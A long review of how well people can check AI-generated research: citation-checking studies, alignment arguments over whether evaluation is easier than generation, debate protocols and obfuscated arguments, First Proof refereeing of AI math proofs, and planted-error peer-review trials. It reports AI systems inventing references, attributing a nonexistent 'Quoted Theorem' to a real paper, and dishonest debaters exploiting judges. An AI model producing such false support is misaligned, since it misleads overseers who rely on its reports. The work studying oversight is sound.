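Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched how 16 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, in fields from law to data science, dealt with sources and citations. Each spent half an hour on their own research task, thinking aloud while using an AI tool of their choice, and then answered questions. They did not know beforehand that the study was about checking.

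Checking a claim against its source was laborious because it usually meant leaving the tool, finding the paper and searching it for the relevant phrase. The search failed if the model had reworded the passage. Responses often began by repeating the question, which made the sources listed below look relevant until somebody read them. One participant, working in a new research area, asked three times for sources and received invented references. Many participants used ChatGPT-4o, and newer tools may invent fewer references, but a real paper that doesn't support the claim takes just as long to rule out as an invented one.

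Participants often decided that a check wasn't worth the effort. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out may never happen. One checked one of four quotations, found it in the paper, and accepted the others. Another rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

Participants most often checked an answer because it conflicted with something they already knew. People who knew a subject well noticed small discrepancies and followed them up, while those new to a topic often did not check at all. Such conflicts are less likely to prompt checks in novel territory, where even an expert has less prior knowledge for an answer to conflict with. The study was small, and its participants were seeking information rather than refereeing new results. It probably understates how often people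 skip checks, because the researchers could not observe decisions that participants made quickly and silently.

### Can people judge work they could not have done?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, disagree about when checking work is easier than producing it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a leading proposal for aligning systems far more capable than people is to have AI agents do an increasing share of the alignment research. Much would then depend on how well people could judge that research.

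Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike finds this in many places besides NP. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can judge staff in a fraction of the time the work took. The most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

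Chance could account for much of that agreement. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual rate, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree on a wrong decision if they share a blind spot. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

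The comparison of hours also changes when the author is a machine. The software researcher Martin Monperrus notes that an AI can draft fifty papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one. Twelve hours of reviewing is far less than 1,000 hours of human work, but far more than a few minutes of computing. Monperrus concludes that machines should do the checking, although that brings back the problems of shared errors and lenient verdicts from AI checkers.

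Leike also lists exceptions. Signing one's own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't judge their quality without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor products. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Reviewers who suspect that a program is malicious can't simply run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

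Wentworth thinks cases where checking is not easier than producing are closer to the norm. In Wentworth's view, people get the idea that checking is easier from NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the selection is biased. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops running. Anyone can do this, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

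In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that thorough research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, will usually reveal faults that the buyer would have paid to avoid but did not know to look for. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth likewise expects alignment research delegated to AI to be bad in ways people miss, because they will not know what to pay attention to. The argument about household objects rests on Wentworth's impressions. Wentworth calls the view testable but says that testing it would be very costly, and one commenter reports mostly finding good design on closer inspection.

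In the comments on Wentworth's two posts, some argue that an overseer who receives a program that might never stop can send it back and ask for one that obviously will. Overseers have to judge only the outputs they accept, not every possible one. A defender of Wentworth's position replies that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error were punishable by death. The counterargument is that nobody would dare to write papers under that threat either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching each fault.

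Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on how much harm a false acceptance would do. A meaningful chance of catching an error is enough for a software team that can repair a bug next week, but not for a theorem that a hundred others will depend on or a judgement that a dangerous system is safe.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains much of the disagreement by sorting research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people judge results by experiments, predictions and mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can only judge the work by thinking and arguing about it, and no later result settles the question. Even a conceptual advance as difficult as relativity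 counts as normal science, because people could test it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science, where experts have a long record of reaching agreement, but much less optimistic about conceptual research, where they keep disagreeing. Mathematics also gives grounds for optimism, since people have judged proofs reasonably well even without software.

That record, however, comes from judging human work, and Carlsmith suggests it may not carry over to AI output because people judge an output partly by the process that produced it. A detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. If the suspect were superhumanly clever, the same details would be much weaker evidence. A referee likewise uses evidence that the author is competent and trying to get things right, and this evidence is harder to get for a model.

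The two kinds of research also overlap. Bowkis and colleagues note that directly testing an advanced AI system's safety would be too dangerous, so researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how relevant the result is. The experiment may be easy to check, but the judgement of relevance is purely conceptual. Carlsmith accepts that making the case for a system's safety is partly conceptual work. Leike's principle therefore seems sound for the experiments but doubtful for the conclusions people most want to draw from them.

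### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In harder cases, a second AI could find flaws for a person to confirm, if confirming a flaw is much easier than finding one. In the method called debate, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. The attacker picks the weakest step, the defender breaks that step into smaller ones, and they repeat this until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check directly, without reading the whole argument.

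*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a serious obstacle that arose when people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, and splits this into two claims: no such factor lies below some number X, and none lies above it. The honest debater can prove by a standard test that the number is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But to say which one, they would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and anyone who could keep doing that could factor the number. If the debate continues into one of these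 ranges, the dishonest debater splits it again. Nearly every range the judge looks at contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard and testing for primality is easy. They saw no such giveaway in the physics debates. To build one of these arguments, they say, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

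A judge will struggle to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one, because in both cases one side says that the argument is probably sound and the other says that it contains an error somewhere but can't point to it. Spot checks help little. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Honest arguments can also be hard to judge, because they can be long and depend on every step. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 steps, and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion.

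Asking a model for the reasoning that convinced it may not help a person check its answer. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often know things through concepts and experience that they can't turn into steps a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a person could judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only if an argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it contains many flaws.

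### What the later theory guarantees, and what it assumes

Some theoretical results avoid the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) makes this assumption and predicts that the number of queries needed to settle a debate grows only logarithmically. It leaves open whether this holds for debaters with realistic computing power.

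*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) assumes limited debaters of similar ability and changes the rules. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one. Alice earns points for correctly identifying Bob's errors.

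Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, knowing that one is false but not which one. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. The main claim then fails, and Alice gains nothing from the obfuscation, because she knows no more than Bob about where the error is.

The drawback is that an honest prover can lose with a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one, a dishonest Bob can still give the same answer, putting each subclaim at 90% and the conclusion at 0%. He is only ten percentage points out on each subclaim, so Alice has only small errors to challenge. An honest prover can therefore count on winning only with what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The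 ten-step argument has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certain to change. A majority vote among many studies, two-thirds of which support a drug, has ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

If no stable argument exists for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. An honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions, and the proof shows that Bob has a good strategy but gives no practical way to find it.

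*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. Bob may either choose a subclaim to examine or object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he objects and is right, she loses. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must then be misdescribed. If Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misdescribed paper, and eleven such picks would raise that to about 96%. If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one misdescribed paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that this argument is too sensitive.

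The saving multiplies when arguments have several layers. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom, but if ρ = 4 at each level, a single random path has at least a 1-in-64 chance of ending at a false one. Honesty is now the best strategy for both debaters on each individual question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers. The limit that Barnes and Christiano described therefore remains, though the newer theory makes it precise.

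An ordinary mathematical proof falls outside that limit. If every step is necessary, ρ equals the number of steps, and random sampling saves no work over reading the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for subclaims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. As an example of the difficulty, an earlier preprint of their own paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, which three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed.

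Both protocols also assume that the final human judgement is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems still to solve. A debate can reduce a long argument to one small question, but if people tend to get that kind of question wrong, the debaters will learn to win by exploiting the mistake.

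## How expert referees have handled new AI mathematics

The best direct evidence of how well people judge new AI mathematics comes from First Proof, a project that research mathematicians launched in February 2026. They collect results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, so the models should not have seen the answers in training. They give the statements to AI systems and ask specialists to read the resulting proofs. These referees have an advantage over anyone judging a truly new result, because a human proof of each statement already exists.

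### Ten problems and a message board

The first batch had ten problems of the kind mathematicians solve on the way to a larger theorem, each with a human proof of at most five pages. Anyone could try them with AI for about a week. The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, but the organisers did not enforce them. The organisers also did not grade the results, which mathematicians discussed on a message board.

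The organisers had also tested AI models on the problems. The models gave a confident proof of every problem, but only two of the proofs were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten. Its staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked for clearer versions of some proofs after hearing from experts, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. On 14 February the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of the six. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five as likely to be correct. The company had thought its solution to problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other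 people's analysis.

OpenAI's researchers, some of them mathematicians, had believed a wrong proof. One of them, James Lee, said that problems 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many on the team. The solutions to both stayed on the list.

Google's entry was a system called Aletheia. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that it solved six of the ten problems, according to a majority of the experts who assessed each solution, and that those experts disagreed only about problem 8. *RMA* (2026), which describes a later blind grading of first-batch solutions, notes that Aletheia released nothing for the other four.

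One Aletheia document on problem 7 shows what readers were up against. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, it contained two proofs. The first had a well-hidden fatal error, and the second relied on the first. The document also left out a condition on the groups it dealt with, which specialists in that area customarily take for granted. A reader from a neighbouring field could easily have objected to the missing condition, which was harmless, and overlooked the real error. (A separate Aletheia proof of the same problem was valid.)

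Nobody could say exactly how many problems AI had solved. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, puts the combined total at six or more, while the mathematician Daniel Litt, in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, says "maybe eight". Litt adds that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Moskowitz reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. Models would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Someone has to read the cited paper to find the first kind of fault and redo the calculation to find the second, but nobody on a message board is obliged to do either.

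### Thirty referees at Harvard

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees. Nature described the batch as the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed problems with human proofs of at most eight pages, and another expert refereed each proof. The contributors also wrote down in advance what was new in their argument and how hard it had been to find. In April, several leading models were given the problems with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten that went into the test.

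The organisers then tested four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, answering a single prompt. The others were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check solutions: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each had 24 hours and one attempt, and each solution could be up to 12 pages long. Server errors stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, which left 39 solutions to grade.

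The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Each problem had three specialists, and two or three of them reported on each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. Solutions had animal code names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that referees would not know which system had written them. Referees could ask each other to clarify a mathematical point, but had to reach their own judgement. They gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The first two grades counted as passing.

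The boundary between minor and major revisions decided whether a flawed proof passed. When some referees asked where it lay, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field repairing the error or gap. If the referee was confident enough in the repair not to need to see it, the revision was minor. Otherwise it was major. This test is more practical than judging the size of an error. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations.

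An editorial board read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
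| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* points out that seven is the combined total for all four systems. The best single system, ProofCouncil, solved six. Momus did poorly, but its developers found signs that technical faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

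### Where the referees agreed

Most of the rejections were unanimous. When referees disagreed, they usually chose neighbouring grades. For example, one referee thought ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 was essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions, mainly because some sentences were hard to understand. In their summaries, the editors mention no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed.

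The hardest case was ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8. The crucial step of the proof relied on a "fact" supposedly in the literature, but one of the two cited papers proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees all found this gap. They thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time trying to prove it, and came up with some ideas. They disagreed only about how much work it would take to fill the gap. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

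The referees agreed more often than two committees at a machine-learning conference, which agreed 77% of the time, although those committees also had to judge each paper's importance. The referees were also not fully independent, since they were in the same building and could ask each other questions.

The referees also knew things that a referee of new work would not. Momus tried to prove false statements in problems 1 and 8. The referees of problem 8 rejected its solution right away, partly because they already had the right answer and so knew the statement was false. Nobody can dismiss a model's proof of an open conjecture in this way, so the referee has to find the faulty step or a counterexample.

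Still, the referees did more than compare each solution with the human one. Problem 5 was to determine whether a heat equation with random disturbances, and a sharp kick whenever the temperature crosses zero, can have more than one long-run statistical state. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion by a different route and also proved something stronger, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. Problem 9 was to find a way of interpreting certain numbers as counts of objects. The three passing solutions gave three different interpretations, and none matched the human one. These cases are the most like refereeing new mathematics, and the referees do not seem to have marked a solution down for being unfamiliar.

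### What was wrong with the failed proofs

Abouzaid and colleagues report a recurring complaint that solutions gave meticulous detail for routine steps and too little for the hard ones. The UCLA solution to problem 9 even explains that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was pleasant to read until the decisive step, which consisted of a vague paragraph, an appeal to "standard arguments", and several citations to important works unrelated to the claim. A referee who knows this can start by checking the steps with less detail.

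Sometimes a false citation took the place of the missing step. Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never enlarge any two-dimensional area. It asks for a proof that if the first box is much thinner than the second, its other sides must be large enough to make up for it in one of two specified ways. ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem", attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few easy steps. The paper exists but doesn't contain that theorem, which was essentially the statement ChatGPT had been asked to prove.

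All three referees noticed the error, but some careful readers would have missed it. Every deduction was valid if one granted the quoted theorem, so checking only the logic would not have exposed the error. Nor would checking only that the reference existed. A reader had to open the cited paper and look for the proposition. The quoted theorem fit the problem perfectly, which was a warning sign because Guth had offered the problem as unpublished.

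Momus failed on the same problem, but its error took much less work to catch. It stated two inequalities on its first page, and a referee tested them by enlarging both boxes by a factor c. The left sides grow by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so a large enough or small enough c will violate such an inequality, whichever way it points.

In problem 3, the fault was in a lemma. The problem involves several coins that each land heads with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When all the coins are tossed, the total weight of the heads is p on average. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked for which values of p this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

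Two small arrangements of coins rule out the inequality for every p between one third and 1 except one half. With two coins of weight one half and p = 0.6, for example, the total reaches 0.6 only if both land heads, which has probability 0.36, so the inequality fails. With three coins of weight one third and p = 0.4, at least two must land heads, which has probability only 0.352. The hard part is the range up to one third. Milojević and Sudakov had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspect that the full range may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

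The UCLA and ChatGPT solutions both tried to prove it for the full range. Each relied on two lemmas, one comparing weighted coins with a simpler case and one estimating a probability for equally weighted coins. Each presented both lemmas as consequences of published work, but the cited sources contained neither. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to UCLA's comparison lemma, which invalidated the proof. They also noticed that even a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open, so the lemma could hardly be a standard fact. Specialists can make this kind of check quickly because they know which questions in their field are unsolved.

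The two failures probably resemble each other because the UCLA harness was built on the same ChatGPT model. The harness cost $637 to run on this problem, compared with $16 for ChatGPT alone, but its output still contained the same kind of false support. The two systems' errors were correlated, as the tests of AI checkers would suggest.

ProofCouncil, which also relied mainly on that model, claimed less, proving the inequality only for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. All three referees recommended minor revisions, although most of the range remained open and the solution had missed the link to the older conjecture. The human solution was also partial, so the verdict "solved" on problem 3 depends on how much the referees thought an answer had to prove.

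Other errors took a specialist to find. ChatGPT's proof for problem 5 cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. The whole difficulty lay in that set. The editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the mistake, but all three referees recommended rejection.

Solutions that passed also had faults, mostly in crediting earlier work. Two solutions to problem 2 followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz so closely that they reused its labels for points, but they never cited it. The editors commented that a journal would probably have rejected the ProofCouncil solution immediately if a person had submitted it. Under the grading rules, it still needed only minor revisions because the mathematics was correct.

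Correct solutions could also be very hard to read. One referee of the UCLA proof for problem 6 rated it essentially flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because its technical arguments were tangled together and unmotivated. Moskowitz reports that some correct answers took hours to decipher. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof with Rachel Ward, named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings.

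### The third batch

By October 2026 the systems had improved a good deal. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five systems on ten new problems whose human proofs ran up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) sets out separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so a correct but copied proof no longer had to get the same grade as an original one.

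Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that correctness was scored from −1 to 1, with zero for a missing answer, and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, got nine right. GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven, a harness called MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, none. *From Solvers to Research* notes that these counts can include proofs with small errors that are easy to fix. It also advises against pooling the results with those from the second batch, because both the problems and the grading changed.

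Negative scores were meant to discourage systems from answering when unsure. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten problems, and three of its answers were wrong. Siege declined five problems and submitted solutions to the other five, of which three were correct. Ten problems are too few to compare the two systems, but the results show that a system can decline half the problems and still send referees wrong proofs.

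First Proof (2026) reports that referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so at least three of its seven correct proofs had inadequate citations. Even in the best system, ProofCouncil, a third of responses had a negative average score for exposition. Referees may therefore be more likely than before to receive a correct proof, without finding it much easier to confirm that it is correct.

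Scores on these problems are not directly comparable with the refereed scores when no expert has read the proofs. Jiang and colleagues ran their system Ansatz on both batches, and an AI verifier accepted full solutions to nine of the ten problems in each. In the second batch these included problem 4, which all four refereed systems had failed to solve. Ansatz may well have solved it. For the third batch, the grading model only compared the final statements with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. The researchers distinguish such results from expert validation, and one of their tests shows why. When the agents reviewed their own intermediate results, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh AI verifier later re-read 206 of the approved results and rejected 20.

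### Correct and already known

First Proof uses only problems with no published solution. On other problems, a referee who finds no error must still check whether the result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to *OpenAI's Astra Solves Ten Decade-Old Math Problems With Machine-Checkable Lean Proofs*, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the database of Erdős problems, found that the model had retrieved solutions from the literature that he had not catalogued, and called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

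Bloom's site listed a problem as "open" if Bloom knew of no solution, but in its announcement OpenAI treated the label as meaning that none existed. A referee asked only whether the mathematics was correct would have had no reason to object, since the solutions were published work. It took Bloom, who kept the list, to see the mistake, and he had not known about the papers either. The AI screening of 700 Erdős problems had the same difficulty, since most of those it addressed already had published solutions.

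In this episode a model found results that the expert had missed, whereas in problem 4 a model cited a theorem that did not exist. In both cases the expert's memory of the literature was not enough, and somebody had to check the papers.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first corrections. By the next day the company had found that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript. Two others used a construction from that manuscript, so OpenAI withdrew all three.

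A wrong sign is a local error, which models now catch fairly well in their own work, so it is a little surprising that this one was still there at publication. It also did the damage that Voevodsky worried about, though on a small scale and for only a day. When one model writes a whole collection at once, the manuscripts can depend on each other before anyone outside has read any of them.

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that counts only those in which somebody had found a fatal mistake within a day, so it doesn't estimate the error rate. First Proof, where referees failed more than half of the June solutions, doesn't provide an estimate either, because OpenAI chose what to release, used a newer model, and attached Lean code to many of the results. The error rate of the remaining prose proofs is unknown until specialists have read them.

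*FrontierMath Erdős* cites Tao's complaint that AI companies and users report their successes and leave out their failures, so nobody knows how many attempts lie behind each result. The examples it lists include OpenAI's announcement on 20 May 2026 that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The missing failures matter to a referee judging how likely the next manuscript is to be right, though they don't cast doubt on a result that experts have already checked.

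Some results need very little refereeing. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, without knowing how the model found the example.

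Long proofs take people more work to check. Erdős Problem #728 was the first that an AI system solved on its own with no earlier solution known. The AI's proof was in Lean, which gave confidence that it was correct but made it hard to read. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* is a prose version, much of it in ChatGPT's words, whose human author checked everything by hand to the standard of a journal submission. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that one of the open problems its system worked on came from a member of its own team, who therefore gave the solution to three outside experts. They judged the result new and the argument "likely correct". The team member and the three experts have since "substantially verified" the proof while preparing a follow-up paper. It took four specialists to get this far with one proof, so it would be hard to check the hundreds of manuscripts in OpenAI's release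 the same way.

### The errors nobody found

First Proof shows which errors referees caught but can't show how many they missed, because nobody planted errors in the solutions and so there is no complete list to compare with. Some of the 17 solutions that passed in June may contain a serious mistake that two or three specialists overlooked.

The overlap between referees could give a rough estimate of how many errors they missed. Suppose two referees read the same proofs separately and each finds eight serious errors, six of which are the same. The second referee then found six of the first referee's eight errors, or 75%. If the second referee is equally good at finding the rest, the eight errors that referee found are 75% of the total, which is about 10.7. Together the two have found ten, so they have probably missed about one. Someone could try this with the June reports, which the organisers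 have published. The estimate would probably be too low, because an error that is hard for one specialist to see is usually hard for another, and because the referees in June could talk to each other.

The known catches are impressive, but they are uneven evidence of how reliably referees find errors. All three referees noticed the invented theorem in problem 4, which suggests that specialists rarely miss a fault of that kind. We can't infer the same about a wrong sign on the ninth page of a dense calculation, or about the hidden error in Aletheia's document on problem 7. OpenAI's experience with problem 2 shows that capable people can believe a wrong proof until someone else finds the error.

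The referees also worked under unusually good conditions. Problem contributors suggested referees from their own fields, the project gave each referee some research funding, and the solutions were short. The referees knew that every solution came from an AI system, which gave them reason to be suspicious, and they had a correct human proof to consult. A journal referee with a 50-page manuscript on an open problem has less time and no such proof, and will probably miss more.

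## How reviewers perform on new research outside mathematics

Measuring how many errors reviewers miss requires knowing where the errors are. Long before AI could write papers, medical editors inserted mistakes into a manuscript, sent it to their journal's own reviewers and counted how many of the mistakes each review mentioned. The results give a baseline for how many errors qualified people catch when they check ordinary work in their own profession.

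### Errors planted in medical papers

In an experiment reported in 1998, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and received 221 reports. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether anonymity affects reviewing, so they hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many weaknesses reviewers found. Reviewers who weren't shown the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although that estimate is imprecise. The verdict may therefore depend on things other than the errors a reviewer finds.

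*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial at the BMJ, a leading medical journal, in which 607 reviewers received three test papers some months apart. Each paper reported a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and contained nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, which undermines the point of such a trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not.

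Journals usually use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently found 29% of the major errors, together they would find about 64%, or between five and six of the nine. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

Training helped reviewers a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compares the three groups in the same trial, which received a day-long workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. On the next paper, two to three months later, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. By the third paper the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for reviewers' initial scores. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded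 that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

The effect of training on verdicts lasted longer. Each paper had nine major errors and deserved rejection. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. About a quarter of untrained reviewers therefore did not recommend rejection, though some of them will have asked for major revisions.

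Counting errors understates what reviewers notice, because a reviewer who has seen enough to reject a paper may stop. One reviewer of a BMJ paper with eight planted errors wrote to Times Higher Education that the review had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered a closer look if the editors wanted one. That reviewer would score at most three out of eight, but the verdict was right. Stopping early can't fully explain the low counts, however, because in the BMJ trial the reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did.

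None of this material was novel. The methods were standard, and the BMJ papers were altered versions of published ones. Some reviewers found this out by searching. The BMJ reviewers also knew they were taking part in a study, which could have made them more or less careful. Every test paper was bad, so the BMJ trial could not measure how often reviewers reject good work.

### Errors that passed peer review

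Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Another way to study reviewing is to look for mistakes in papers that reviewers have already approved. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this by running a checker built on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR (another large machine-learning conference) and the journal TMLR. One model looked for objective mistakes, such as an incorrect formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table. A second model then tried to remove the false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

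The researchers then read 60 of the papers and judged all 316 possible mistakes the checker had flagged in them. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most of these were minor, but the researchers considered 86 potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. One paper, for instance, reported training a model on the first 15 million entries of a dataset that has only about 300,000.

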